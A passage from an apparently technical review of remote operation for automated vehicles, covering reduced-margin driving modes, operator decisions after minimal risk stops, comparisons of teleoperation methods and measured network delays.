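*Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving* (2020) makes a similar correction for a car that swerves around a braking vehicle. It calculates how much room the car takes up as it rotates, then adds a separate lateral safe distance. The same two steps would suit limited automated driving, because a designer who reduces the lateral distance must still allow for all the room the car takes up as it rotates.

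People are a bigger concern than the bin, and braking cannot make up for the missing side clearance. Someone who steps out from behind the bin at a normal walking pace covers 0.35 m in a quarter of a second. With a 0.3 s delay, the brakes would not yet have started to slow the van, whatever its speed. A lower speed still reduces the harm, since the van has about 15% as much kinetic energy at 11 km/h as at 28 km/h.

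There seems to be no generally agreed value for how much side clearance is enough. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports on a test programme that includes a stopped vehicle partially blocking the lane. Most of the tests use time to collision, which is the gap ahead divided by the closing speed, but the partially blocked lane test does not. This makes sense, because time to collision is a poor guide to how closely a car passes something beside it. The programme rates behaviour from aggressive to ultra-conservative, and some of the boundaries between ratings are engineering calibrations for that study's vehicle and test cases. The designer of a limited mode would likewise have to choose a side clearance and justify it for the particular vehicle.

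### Why the operator has to keep watching

Shi and colleagues explain why some decisions by a remote operator require continuous monitoring afterwards. Suppose the ADS detects an object and stops, and the operator tells it that the area is drivable. The vehicle then proceeds, but the operator's input may have made the ADS ignore an object it had correctly detected, so the ADS may no longer avoid hitting it.

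Shi and colleagues therefore consider monitoring mandatory when the operator directs the vehicle into an area outside its ODD that it would not have entered on its own. Inside the ODD, the ADS can avoid collisions by itself, so the operator may release a manoeuvre without watching it.

They also expect the ADS to verify the operator's input and to replan or override it where necessary. But if the ADS relies on its own detection, it will not drive on, and the operator's help achieves nothing. The input is useful only if the ADS gives it more weight than its own detection, and the check then offers less protection when the operator might be wrong.

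In limited automated driving, the cage stops reacting to anything between the edge of the clear zone and the edge of the focus zone, without the operator telling the van that the bin is harmless. For an object in that strip, the effect on the cage is much the same as in Shi and colleagues' example, but the effect is also broader because the smaller zone applies to every object around the van, including any the operator has not noticed.

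It is debatable whether the van is then outside its ODD, because the road and the weather may be conditions it was designed for. If the designers had also tested the ADS thoroughly with the smaller zone and a matching speed limit, they could include narrow gaps in the ODD, and by Shi and colleagues' reasoning the operator would not have to monitor the van. The Clausthal group has not published such tests. Until someone does, it is safer to assume that the van is operating beyond what its designers have shown to be safe, so monitoring should be mandatory.

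### What a person can and cannot replace

Monitoring does not necessarily make up for the lost margin. The operator has to recognise a hazard and press a button, and the command then has to cross the network. The table compares an optimistic assumption of one second for these steps with an assumed 0.3 s for the cage. Both columns use a deceleration of 4 m/s².

| Free distance ahead | Highest safe speed if the cage brakes | Highest safe speed if the operator brakes |
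|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 7 km/h | 3 km/h |
| 2 m | 11 km/h | 6 km/h |
| 5 m | 19 km/h | 13 km/h |
| 10 m | 28 km/h | 21 km/h |

At 11 km/h, the operator needs about 4 m to stop the van, twice the length of the zone in the example. If an obstacle appears 2 m ahead, the operator cannot stop in time, and only the cage can prevent a collision. The cage should therefore stay on throughout limited automated driving, and the software should enforce this.

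The operator is more useful before anything enters the zone. A person can see a child on the pavement behind the bin, or snow on the road, which the lidar detector cannot recognise. An operator who notices the child early has several seconds to stop the van, so a one-second delay matters much less.

Judging side clearance is harder because 20 cm and 35 cm are difficult to tell apart in a front or rear camera picture. The lidar drawing should help, but Aniculaesei and colleagues deliberately draw the vehicle larger than it is. This is cautious, but it could make a passable gap look blocked. Showing the smallest measured distance on each side as a number would be more useful.

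The operator also has to pay attention. Aslam and colleagues criticise another remote monitoring system for relying on human experts, who may not consistently notice every detail. The same criticism applies to their own design whenever the operator must guard against something the cage now ignores. Limited automated driving does make the task easier than general supervision, because the operator watches only one van and one gap, perhaps for ten seconds.

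A person can therefore judge whether this situation needs the usual margin, but cannot provide the protection the margin would give if that judgement is wrong. Aniculaesei and colleagues partly acknowledge this in their 2025 article, writing that the operator's manual reconfiguration limits how far the ADS can assure safety.

The vehicle must replace some of what limited automated driving gives up. Shi and colleagues list several possible safeguards, including a maximum speed that depends on how close the surrounding objects are. The formula above gives such a limit for objects ahead. The van may drive at up to 19 km/h when the nearest obstacle in its path is 5 m away, and must slow to 11 km/h by the time the obstacle is 2 m away. For objects at the side, the designers would need a separate limit based on how accurately the van steers and how badly it could injure someone.

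### Other ways to define a degraded mode

In many degraded modes, a vehicle attempts less because a fault has reduced its ability. An engine's limp-home mode is a familiar example. The 2025 article by Aniculaesei and colleagues reviews similar ideas for automated vehicles, including a 2020 design by Matute-Peaspan, Perez and Zubizarreta that keeps a vehicle driving with reduced functionality until it reaches a safe stop.

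Ian Colwell and colleagues proposed a more general version in their 2018 paper *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*. The vehicle keeps a description of its ODD in its software and, when a component fails, narrows it to the conditions that the remaining components can handle. A vehicle that has lost its long-range radar, for instance, might rule out motorways but continue on slow urban roads.

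This approach would not get the parcel van past the bin. All the van's components are working, so it has no lost capability to compensate for. Instead, the operator is choosing to relax a margin. After a fault, the designers must show that the vehicle can still drive safely with what it has left, whereas when an operator relaxes the margin, they must show that the vehicle does not need the full margin in this place at this moment.

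*The Story of Resilience, Part 4*, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, gives an argument for this. Engineers normally set safety requirements before a system goes into use, so they must design for the worst of many possible situations. A system that assesses risk while it is running needs to consider only its current situation. The likely harm is small when a vehicle passes a bin on an empty street at 11 km/h, so the usual margin may be excessive. But the argument depends on the system assessing the situation correctly. If it misses a child hiding behind the bin, a reduced margin may be too small.

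In their 2019 paper *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Philip Koopman, Beth Osyk and Jack Weast suggested making such choices in advance by dividing the ODD into smaller parts, called micro-ODDs, each with its own assumptions and safety rules. A single rule for the whole ODD has to allow for the worst roads and weather, which makes the vehicle too cautious everywhere else. Engineers can prove more about safety within a micro-ODD because they need fewer assumptions. The proof holds only if the vehicle has selected the right micro-ODD, which shifts much of the uncertainty to the moment when it switches from one to another.

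Micro-ODDs suit limited automated driving better than the other approaches. A designer could define one for a stationary obstacle, a dry road, a maximum of 11 km/h and no people within 5 m, and test the smaller zone under those conditions. The operator would then confirm that the conditions apply instead of deciding how much safety the van can give up. The operator could still be wrong, but would have a definite list to check, and the vehicle could check some of it too.

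The distinction between a fault and a choice matters most when a vehicle has a failed sensor and also faces a narrow gap. If a van's lidar fails, the van needs a larger margin because its measurements are less reliable, but the gap requires a smaller one. Selecting limited automated driving would be a mistake in that case, and the software should refuse the mode unless the relevant sensors are working normally.

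The 2025 article blurs this distinction. Its discussion of safety standards lists both the emergency stop and limited automated driving as possible fail-safe reactions to a sensor blocked by leaves. A blocked camera would justify a lower speed but not a smaller safe zone. The article's worked scenario avoids the problem because the van stays stopped until the postman has cleaned the lens. If the designers want a mode for driving with weaker sensors, it should be a separate mode that lowers the speed and keeps or enlarges the safe zone.

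### When the mode should end

In the Clausthal design, the operator has to restore the full margin after the gap. The group describes no limit on how far or how long the van may drive in the limited mode.

A distance limit is the most natural addition. The operator could approve the mode for 15 m, for example, or up to a point on the map beyond the bin. The limit must allow for the van's length. If the cage restored the full zone when only the front bumper had passed the bin, it might detect the bin beside the rear wheels and stop the van in the gap.

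At the end of that distance, the software could restore the full safety margin automatically but keep the lower speed until the operator confirms the return to full automated driving. The van would then never keep driving with the smaller margin just because the operator was slow to respond.

The permission also needs a time limit. At 11 km/h, the van covers 15 m in about five seconds. If it is still in the gap after twenty, something has delayed it and the street may have changed since the operator gave permission, so the van should stop and request permission again. A time limit alone would work poorly, because a van that had waited for a cyclist might run out of time just as it started to pass the bin.

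New hazards should end the mode immediately. The cage already stops the van for an obstacle in the clear zone, but it does not react to one that appears in the strip outside that zone. The designers could limit the exception to the object the operator approved. PLUTO's software already groups lidar points into objects, so it might be able to store the bin's position and keep the full focus zone for everything else. The van would then stop for a pedestrian who walked into the focus zone, but not for the bin. This would require more reliable object tracking than the group has demonstrated, and the software might treat a person standing right beside the bin as part of it.

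The vehicle could also watch for changes in its operating conditions. *Learning Monitorable Operational Design Domains for Assured Autonomy* presents a method for learning monitors that predict, from a sequence of observations, whether a system is about to leave its ODD. A monitor for the limited mode could warn that the light is fading or the road is getting slippery before the smaller margin becomes unsafe. The van should also stop if it loses its connection to the operator, because the mode depends on somebody watching.

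## How an operator decides whether a stopped vehicle should stay, move or resume

Limits on speed, distance and time make a degraded mode safer, but the operator must first decide whether the vehicle should move at all. Kröger and Brettin found that regulations and standards cover how a vehicle reaches its stop in far more detail than how it leaves it. Their list of the operator's tasks, combined with the Clausthal procedure, suggests this sequence:

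1. Find out why the vehicle stopped.
2. Check which of its functions still work.
3. Judge how dangerous its position is.
4. Compare the available modes, including leaving it where it is.
5. Authorise one of them.
6. Watch the vehicle while it moves.
7. Confirm that it is driving normally or has reached a safer place, or stop it again.

The steps overlap in practice. If the vehicle is standing in a motorway lane, the operator has to judge its position almost immediately, even if the cause of the stop is still unclear. The operator can switch on the hazard lights without diagnosing the cause.

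Kröger and Brettin's preprint covers private cars approved for automated driving on certain public roads. They note that fleets bring further problems because several vehicles may need the same stretch of hard shoulder.

### Finding the cause and checking the vehicle

Kröger and Brettin list 27 causes of an MRM in three groups. Seventeen are driving failures within the ODD, such as a hardware fault, a lost radio connection or an object on the road. Four involve reaching or exceeding the limits of the ODD. The other six are events the designers did not expect or consider, including a known hazard that is stronger than they assumed.

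An operator can learn little about what to do from the group alone, since driving failures include both a dead power supply and fog. The two engineers also put heavy rain in this group, but later use rain as an example of an ODD limit. They count a broken sensor as a driving failure and unreliable sensor data as an ODD limit, though an operator in a control room may not be able to tell them apart.

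The operator mainly needs to know whether the cause of the stop has passed and how soon it could return. A car that resumes between two rain showers may have to stop again a kilometre later, perhaps in a worse place.

The next step is a health check. If it confirms that the cause of the stop has gone, the vehicle can prepare to rejoin traffic. If not, somebody has to arrange its removal. Partial failures fall between these outcomes. A car that has lost one of its two power supplies may still drive normally, but it has no backup if the other one fails. Where no specific rule exists, Kröger and Brettin suggest that the operator, probably with the manufacturer, might take responsibility for a short trip at reduced performance.

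To check the vehicle's health, the operator relies mainly on data from the vehicle itself, including the sensors that may have caused the stop. If the vehicle cannot supply reliable data, the operator has to get the information elsewhere, for example from a technical service.

The operator needs to know the state of each function that the next movement requires, so a single "healthy" or "faulty" light would be a poor basis for a decision. A car that only has to pull onto the hard shoulder needs steering, brakes and a good view to the side and rear, but it can probably do without the radar that detects objects 200 m ahead.

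### Comparing the risk of staying with the risk of moving

The table summarizes Kröger and Brettin's discussion of stops in a lane and on the shoulder. "Limping" means driving a short distance with reduced capability.

| Position | After a fault | After an ODD limit or unexpected event |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway lane | Check whether the car can limp to the shoulder | Check immediately whether it can continue |
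| Motorway shoulder | Compare staying with rejoining traffic or limping to an exit | Resume if the problem has passed and merging is safe enough; otherwise stay or limp to an exit |
| Urban or rural lane | Move to the side unless the fault makes that riskier | Move slowly to the side if the risk is acceptable |
| Urban or rural shoulder | Stay while somebody arranges a repair | Stay, or resume once the problem has passed |

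The risk levels behind these recommendations are illustrative, and the two engineers say that real data could change their order.

Moving the car can be more dangerous than leaving it where it is, so the operator needs to consider more than whether the cause of the stop has gone. The operator may lose the connection partway through the move, or the fault may make the car swerve into the next lane. Other drivers may be confused when a car they expected to stay put starts to move. Even a car in working order may be safer staying on a motorway shoulder, because it would have to join fast traffic from a standstill.

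A simple formula shows which facts matter. Suppose *h* is the chance per minute that another vehicle hits the car where it stands, and *h*′ is the chance per minute in the safer place. A recovery crew will arrive in *T* minutes, and the move itself carries a collision risk *m*. If all the collisions would be equally severe and the chances are small, moving is better when

*m* < (*h* − *h*′)*T*

If the risk to a stopped car were 0.1% per minute in a motorway lane and 0.001% per minute on the shoulder (both invented values), and the wait were 30 minutes, moving from the lane to the shoulder would be worthwhile if the move carried a risk below about 3%. If the same car with the same fault were already on the shoulder, driving slowly to an exit where it would be completely safe would be worthwhile only if the risk of the drive were below 0.03%, about a hundredth of the limit for leaving the lane.

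The limit for leaving the lane also depends on the waiting time, and would fall from about 3% to 0.5% if the crew were only five minutes away. Each minute the operator spends deciding with the vehicle in the lane adds another 0.1% to the risk. Kröger and Brettin give no values for any of these quantities, and an operator would rarely know them well. But even rough estimates can help an operator tell an easy decision from a close one.

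### Scenario trees

To see how such decisions could unfold, Kröger and Brettin developed "scenario trees" for five of the 27 causes in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight knowledgeable participants. Each tree starts with one cause and branches at yes-or-no questions about what works, what the surroundings are like and what the operator can do. Each chain of answers leads to an end state.

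Their published example starts with a failure of the internal power supply. The following tree is a simplified illustration of the method for that failure, not a copy of theirs:

1. Does a backup supply still power the steering, the brakes and the ADS? If not, the car cannot move under its own control, and the operator sends a recovery crew.
2. Can the car still send pictures and status data? If not, the operator contacts the occupants or a technical service and does not authorise a move.
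3. Has the main supply recovered, and does a self-check confirm this? If so, the operator can consider a return to normal driving.
4. If the main supply is still dead, is the car's position acceptable until a crew arrives? If so, it stays.
5. If the position is not acceptable, can the backup supply carry the car to a safer place? If so, it limps there. If not, it stays, although its position is unacceptable.

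These five questions lead to six end states because most answers end the questioning. If every answer led to a further question, five questions would produce 32 end states and ten would produce 1,024. This helps explain why Kröger and Brettin needed many assumptions to keep their trees manageable. They take the number of assumptions as a sign of how complex the operator's situation is.

In most of the cases the two engineers studied, the car could safely begin the minimal risk maneuver and reach its minimal risk condition. In some, however, it would have kept driving in violation of traffic rules or in conditions it wasn't designed for. A procedure that starts when the car stops can't help in those cases, and the engineers ask whether somebody should monitor such vehicles continuously.

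Many chains ended with the car returning to traffic temporarily to reduce the risk, sometimes with a partly defective ADS. So the partial failures that the rules don't cover may be a fairly common problem for operators. The trees can't show how common, because their questions carry no probabilities and brainstorming is better suited to identifying possible events than to estimating their frequency.

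The exercise also produced practical suggestions, such as not letting accidental contact with the driver's controls end automated driving and using "smart" door locks to prevent some stops.

### When staying and moving are both unacceptable

An operator can compare the risks of staying and moving and choose the smaller one, but even that risk may be too large. If staying in the lane carries a 3% risk of a collision and moving carries a 2% risk, the operator should move the car, but few people would accept a 2% chance of a crash as part of a normal service. Kröger and Brettin call the choice between two unacceptable options a difficult decision and warn that it could cause legal problems.

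Their main proposal is to prevent the situation by excluding from the ODD any road where an MRM would end in an unacceptable position, even if the ADS can drive on it. A long bridge without a hard shoulder would be an obvious candidate. The ADS might cross it easily on almost every trip, but a fault halfway across would leave the car in a live lane. Under the proposal, the car would take another route or hand over to a human driver before the bridge.

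The proposal has the advantage of moving the decision from an operator under pressure to an engineer with time to think, but it can't rule out every unacceptable stop. A severe fault may stop a car in a live lane even when there is a usable shoulder, and a stop that was acceptable at noon may be dangerous in the evening rush hour. Taken literally, the proposal would exclude almost every motorway.

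A workable version would have to consider how often such stops occur. Kröger and Brettin cite a 2021 paper in which Gyllenhammar and colleagues judge whether an MRC is acceptable from the frequency of MRMs, the risk of the position and how quickly somebody resolves the stop. Under this approach, a stop in a lane might be acceptable if it is rare and an operator can clear it within a minute, but would not be if such stops are frequent and require a tow truck.

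The other option Kröger and Brettin mention is to let the car limp a little further and stop somewhere better. This makes sense when the fault still allows controlled driving, but it prolongs a manoeuvre that may be urgent.

*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem et al., 2026) proposes a related restriction on what an operator may do after the stop. In its example, an automated vehicle reaches roadworks it cannot handle and calls an operator, who guides it through and then hands control back. If the connection fails in the middle of the roadworks, the ADS would have to stop the vehicle safely in the same conditions it could not handle.

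They argue that remote operation inside the ADS's ODD is largely unnecessary, because the ADS could drive there itself, while remote operation outside the ODD has no reliable backup. The first half is too simple, because an ADS that stops for a harmless shadow may be inside its ODD and still need help. The second half is much stronger, and it applies to any operator who is about to move a car with a serious fault.

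Brettin and colleagues propose a separate ODD for remote operation. An operator may assist or drive the vehicle only where it can still perform an MRM without a connection, preferably using a system built for that purpose. They acknowledge that this system must handle conditions that the ADS could not, but its task is much smaller because it only has to bring the vehicle to a suitable stop, not complete the trip. They allow that emergencies might justify breaking the rule, for example to rescue people in a natural disaster.

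The proposal is a concept with a worked example, so it provides no evidence that such a system would perform well. It is still useful because it prompts operators to ask, before they authorise any move, what the vehicle will do if the connection fails halfway.

### The control centre's state diagram

The diagram by Wolf and colleagues shows the operator's decision as part of a normal day of service. They divide the control centre's work between a fleet manager, who oversees many vehicles and makes no safety-critical decisions, and a remote operator, who deals with one vehicle at a time. A field operator can go to the vehicle if remote help fails.

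At the start of the day, the field operator checks and switches on the vehicle, and the remote operator connects to it, activates the ADS and authorises it to set off. The vehicle then moves between four main states.

| State | What happens | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Unmonitored automated driving | The vehicle drives itself, and the fleet manager oversees the fleet | An operator starts monitoring, or the ADS performs an MRM and requests an operator |
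| Monitored automated driving | The vehicle drives itself while an operator watches | The operator stops monitoring, or the operator or ADS triggers an MRM |
| Activated MRC | The vehicle stands still with the ADS running | The operator releases it, enters an alternative manoeuvre or deactivates the ADS |
| Deactivated MRC | The vehicle stands still with the ADS off | The operator reactivates the ADS, or a field operator takes over on site |

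The operator's main decision comes once the vehicle has activated a minimal risk condition (MRC). The operator first tries to release the vehicle, then tries an alternative manoeuvre through remote assistance or remote driving, and deactivates the automated driving system (ADS) only if neither works. If an alternative manoeuvre fails because of a poor connection or a missing ADS function, the vehicle remains in the activated MRC. The operator also deactivates the ADS at the end of the day.

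Wolf and colleagues order these branches by what is possible, whereas Kröger and Brettin compare the options by risk. They differ because the diagram is based on the assumption that every MRM ends safely, so a stationary vehicle can wait while the operator works through the branches. That assumption fails when the vehicle stops in a motorway lane. Deactivation is then the most dangerous branch in one respect, because it leaves the vehicle in the lane until somebody arrives.

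The diagram also has no direct path for a vehicle that should move to the shoulder and stay there. A successful alternative manoeuvre leads back to monitored automated driving, and the vehicle would then have to perform another MRM to stop on the shoulder. A vehicle whose ADS can no longer drive could not follow this path. Adding a transition from remote driving straight to a new MRC would solve this.

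Specialists in remote operation, ADS manufacturing, fleet operation, mobile communications and vehicle testing developed the diagram from existing research and regular discussions. They also studied safety drivers' training documents, interviewed drivers and visited routes at two locations. Wolf and colleagues say the diagram still needs to be validated in real-world operation. They also drew a version without remote driving to comply with German law at the time, though Germany has since adopted rules for remotely driven vehicles.

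### Which form of remote help suits which problem

Once a vehicle needs an alternative manoeuvre, the operator has to choose how to help. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of the options. A disengagement occurs when the ADS stops performing the driving task. The team identified typical causes using an analysis of 2,629 disengagements that companies reported to the California Department of Motor Vehicles between December 2020 and November 2021. Problems detecting objects (708) and planning a path (669) accounted for just over half.

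The team then built five scenarios in a driving simulator and showed videos of them to eight experts from research and industry. For each scenario, the experts ranked six methods of remote help, with 1 as the best rank. Some methods shared a rank.

| Method | What the operator does | Object that isn't there | Unmapped roadworks | Badly parked car at a junction | Parked car blocking the lane | Left turn across busy traffic |
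|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Steers, brakes and accelerates | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Shared control | Drives, but software can correct dangerous inputs | 6 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Trajectory guidance | Draws a trajectory for the vehicle to follow | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Waypoint guidance | Sets points through which the ADS plans a path | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Collaborative planning | Chooses a path that the ADS suggests | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
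| Perception modification | Corrects the ADS's model of its surroundings | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Brecht and colleagues classify the top three methods in the table as remote driving and the other three as remote assistance. The experts preferred assistance when the problem was static, clearly visible and limited to one place. For example, an operator can quickly correct a false detection, and the ADS can then continue by itself. They preferred remote driving when the situation kept changing, when the vehicle had to negotiate with other road users, or when it needed help over a longer distance.

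Like the parked car that blocks the lane, the parcel van's bin is a stationary obstacle that the operator can see a way round. Collaborative planning, in which the operator asks the ADS to suggest a path and then approves it, would be a natural choice, but the Clausthal menu does not offer it. The operator can instead reduce the van's safety margin or drive it remotely.

Shared control ranked first overall because the experts thought it could solve the widest range of problems. It ranked last for phantom objects, which the ADS detects although nothing is there, because software that corrects dangerous inputs will also intervene when an operator tries to drive through one. Brecht and colleagues therefore suggest letting the operator overrule the ADS's perception while driving, and they recommend combining shared control with collaborative planning and perception modification.

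The experts also rated the methods on five criteria. Remote assistance did better on time, mental demand, resistance to network problems and the risk from operator mistakes. Remote driving did better on controllability, the operator's ability to recognise a critical situation and respond to it. An operator who is steering can change course immediately, but one who has approved a path usually can't change it once the vehicle has set off.

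The time ratings are open to question because the experts assumed that an operator could disconnect immediately after correcting the ADS's perception. Shi and colleagues consider monitoring mandatory when such a correction takes the vehicle somewhere outside its ODD that it would not have entered alone. Monitoring might remove much of perception modification's speed advantage, and Brecht and colleagues accept that the need for it would affect the ratings.

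The study measured expert opinion rather than performance. Nobody used the six methods in a real system, and the experts may have imagined them differently. The team also assumed that every part of the ADS worked, so the rankings do not directly apply to a vehicle with a broken sensor.

In *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, Hans and Walter (2025) reached a more favourable view of remote driving. They considered an automated lorry that travels between depots, mainly on motorways. They reasoned about which kind of help would suit each of six layers of driving conditions, from the road itself to the radio network.

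They favour remote driving for roadworks and accidents because a person can interpret temporary signs and keep driving for as long as necessary. They consider assistance sufficient at toll and weigh stations, where the procedure is predictable and the main problem is understanding the staff. In bad weather, they favour remote driving for immediate problems, such as snow-covered traffic lights, and assistance for planning another route. Assistance also works better over a weak network. When another road user does something unexpected, neither method usually helps because there is no time to hand over control.

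They favour remote driving partly because an operator could take over before the lorry reaches a difficult stretch, so it would not have to stop. They leave open whether such a handover is safe. This advantage disappears once the vehicle has stopped, so their conclusion is weaker for an operator dealing with a minimal risk condition (MRC).

Hans and Walter did no experiments, so the evaluation that they say confirms their hypotheses is based on reasoning. Hans also works for Vay, which provides remote driving. Still, their criteria largely agree with those of Brecht and colleagues. The clearest disagreement is over roadworks, where the eight experts ranked shared control first but rated assistance and driving about equally overall.

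### A sensor fault in a motorway lane

Suppose a private car is driving itself in the right-hand lane of a motorway when its front lidar stops sending data. The ADS stops the car in the lane because its designers do not allow it to cross onto the hard shoulder without lidar. The cameras, radar, steering and brakes still work, and the shoulder beside the car is empty. A recovery crew can arrive in 30 minutes. These details are invented, as are the risk figures in the earlier example.

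The operator switches on the hazard lights, looks at the rear camera and requests a self-check. Spray from a lorry might have blinded the lidar for a few seconds, or the sensor might have failed permanently.

If the data has returned and the self-check finds no fault, the operator could select full automated driving. The vehicle would then have to accelerate in a live lane, and at 2 m/s² it needs about 11 seconds and 123 m to reach 80 km/h. A car approaching from behind at a steady 120 km/h covers about 370 m in that time, so it would catch up if it started less than about 250 m back. The operator would need a much larger gap, or could have the vehicle pull onto the shoulder first and gain speed there.

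If the lidar still isn't working, the operator cannot use full automated driving or the Clausthal version of limited automated driving, which has a smaller safety margin.

A degraded mode designed for this fault would be better. It would keep the full margin, limit the speed to perhaps 10 km/h and let the ADS pull over using the remaining sensors while the operator watched. The designers would have to develop and test this mode in advance, because an operator can't invent one during an emergency. The tests would have to include whether the car fits on the shoulder with the full margin on both sides.

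Whether remote assistance will work depends on what the automated driving system (ADS) can still do. Perception modification would not help, because the ADS is missing data, not misreading it. Collaborative planning might work if the ADS can calculate a path to the shoulder and check it with the cameras and radar. The shoulder suits remote assistance because it is static and easy to see, but the fast traffic approaching from behind is a reason to use remote driving instead.

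With remote driving, the ADS does not have to plan a path. A 40 m move takes about 14 seconds at 10 km/h. The operator needs a clear view of the shoulder and the traffic behind, and must know whether the collision-prevention software relies on the missing lidar. If the connection fails halfway, the car could end up across the edge of the lane. Under the rule Brettin and colleagues propose, the operator should therefore start only if the car can complete a suitable stop without help.

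If an occupant is fit and licensed to drive and the controls are available, it may be simpler for them to steer the car onto the shoulder, since they can see the road directly. The operator would have to ask, because a passenger who has just experienced an emergency stop may not be ready to drive.

The last option is to leave the car in the lane, deactivate the ADS and wait for the crew. This would be right if the steering were faulty, the shoulder were full or the pictures were too poor to guide a move. With the invented figures, waiting carries a collision risk of about 3%. Any way of reaching the shoulder with a clearly lower risk is better, so the operator should choose the safest one quickly available.

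Once the car starts to cross onto the shoulder, pressing stop is not clearly the cautious choice, because a car standing diagonally across the edge of the lane may be harder to avoid than one standing straight. The operator should therefore check that the whole path is clear before authorising the move. After the halfway point, the operator should normally let the car finish unless something is directly in its way.

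When the car reaches the shoulder, the operator confirms that it is completely out of the lane and compares the risks again. Driving on slowly to an exit would now be justified only if the risk were below 0.03%. That is hard to establish when the lidar has failed, so the car should wait on the shoulder for the recovery crew.

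## Network delay and lost connections

An operator who guides a car onto the hard shoulder sees the road as it was a moment ago, and the car responds a moment after each command. Both delays are usually short, but they vary, and sometimes the connection fails completely.

### Where the delay comes from

The vehicle's camera captures an image, an on-board computer encodes it, the mobile network carries it to the control centre (the uplink), and a second computer decodes it for the operator's screen. Engineers call the time from camera to screen the glass-to-glass delay. The operator must then react, the command must travel back to the vehicle (the downlink), and the steering or brakes must move.

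In *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026) timed these steps on a car in Luxembourg City. They put a light in front of the car's camera, a light sensor on the operator's screen, and motion sensors on both steering wheels. The table gives the average times they measured on a commercial 5G network.

| Step | Average delay |
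|---|---|
| Camera captures the picture and passes it on | about 120 ms |
| Car's computer prepares the video | 39 ms |
| Uplink | 15 ms |
| Control centre's computer processes the video | 11 ms |
| Screen shows the picture | 8 ms |
| Operator's steering wheel registers a movement | 5 ms |
| Software at both ends handles the command | 20 ms |
| Downlink | 10 ms |
| Car's steering responds | about 270 ms |
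| Total, without the operator's reaction | about 500 ms |

The network accounted for only about 25 ms of the total delay. The median total delay was 516 ms on 4G and 498 ms on 5G. The difference was small partly because this 5G service still relied on the 4G core network. A faster camera and steering system would have reduced this car's delay far more than a faster network.

Provost and colleagues calculated the camera and steering values by subtraction, so these also include any delay the team overlooked. They measured steering but not braking, which may respond at a different speed. The car was parked, so it never switched between base stations.

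The same research centre had tested a remotely driven Kia Soul a year earlier. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025) found an average glass-to-glass delay of 202 ms, with a range of 150 ms to over 300 ms. They measured it by filming two clocks side by side, a method accurate only to about 50 ms. A command and its reply took 47 ms on average and occasionally 120 ms. The car's steering sometimes lagged the operator's by up to 750 ms, and the team considered the system safe only below 20 km/h.

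### How much the delay varies on the road

The usual network targets for remote driving come from 5GAA, an association of car makers and telecommunications companies. 99% of the video data should arrive within 100 ms and 99.999% of the commands within 20 ms. Late data counts as lost, which makes sense because an old picture of a moving scene can be worse than none.

Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) compared a real network with these targets in *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks*. They drove loops of 4 to 6 km through Minneapolis about 70 times while streaming camera, lidar and command data. With raw video from one camera, 29% of the frames took more than 100 ms. One form of compression cut this to about 0.5%, or about one late frame every seven seconds at 30 frames per second. With three cameras, 13% of the frames were late on one streaming system and 3.6%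 on another.

Late frames tend to come in clusters. The delay often jumped when the car switched between base stations, and several switches in quick succession made it much worse. In one recorded loop, the delay rose from 0.1 s to 4 s and stayed high for more than 30 s. When the network can't send frames immediately, they queue up in the car and the video falls further behind. The operator may then see smooth video of the street as it looked several seconds ago. As a simple safeguard, the screen could show the video's age and warn the operator when it passes a limit.

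Commands are much smaller than video and travelled faster, with a median delay of 17 ms. Even so, only 64% met the 20 ms target. Missing it by a few milliseconds hardly matters when an operator is choosing a mode, but the public network's 64% is far below the 99.999% standard for remote driving.

Lidar data was the hardest to send. A single sensor with 64 laser beams produced 277 Mbit/s, several times the average upload speed of any of the three networks. Even after the team thinned out the data, the median delay was 2 s. The Clausthal control centre shows lidar points in its drawing of the safe zone, so a van with eight lidar sensors would have to send a much smaller selection, such as the points closest to it. The cage can still use all the data because it runs on board.

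*Support of Teleoperated Driving with 5G Networks* (Lucas-Estañ, Coll-Perales and colleagues, 2023) explains why uploads are a bottleneck. Most 5G networks divide their radio time between downloads and uploads, and two common arrangements give uploads only 20%. With that share, one vehicle sending four camera streams at a total of 32 Mbit/s needs a 60 MHz channel to meet the target in the paper's model. A 30 MHz channel is enough if uploads get half the time, or if the video is reduced to 14 Mbit/s or less, which makes the picture poorer.

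A control centre could adjust the balance between picture sharpness and delay to suit the situation. While the vehicle is standing still, the operator can wait an extra second for a picture sharp enough to show whether a shape behind a bin is a child. Once the vehicle moves, keeping the delay short is more important than sharpness.

A second radio link can cover some of the gaps in a connection. In *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis*, Cauchi, Solida and colleagues (2026) drove around Modena at about 30 km/h and sent the same video over 5G and over a short-range radio link to roadside receivers. The data arrived first over the short-range link in 96.7% of comparisons. That link dropped out wherever there were no receivers nearby, and 5G then kept the video going. 5G also had gaps, so using both links makes a complete loss of connection less likely but still possible.

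### Why the same delay matters more for some tasks

5GAA (2021) divides driving into three levels with different time scales. Choosing a route can take a long time, planning a manoeuvre takes seconds, and controlling the steering and brakes takes milliseconds. Choosing a driving mode for a stopped vehicle is one of the slower tasks. If a van is waiting in front of a bin on an empty street, it makes little difference whether the command arrives after 50 ms or 2 s. The delay becomes dangerous only if the scene changes before the command arrives.

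Supervising limited automated driving is different because the operator may have to stop a moving van. The earlier estimate allowed one second for the operator and the network together. If the operator alone needs one second, sending pictures and commands adds 0.25 s, and the van brakes gently at 3 m/s², the van needs about 4.8 m to stop from 10 km/h and 22 m from 30 km/h. The table shows the effect of longer delays.

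| Delay in pictures and commands | Stopping distance from 10 km/h | Stopping distance from 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 4.8 m | 22 m |
| 0.5 s | 5.5 m | 24 m |
| 1 s | 6.8 m | 28 m |
| 4 s | 15 m | 53 m |

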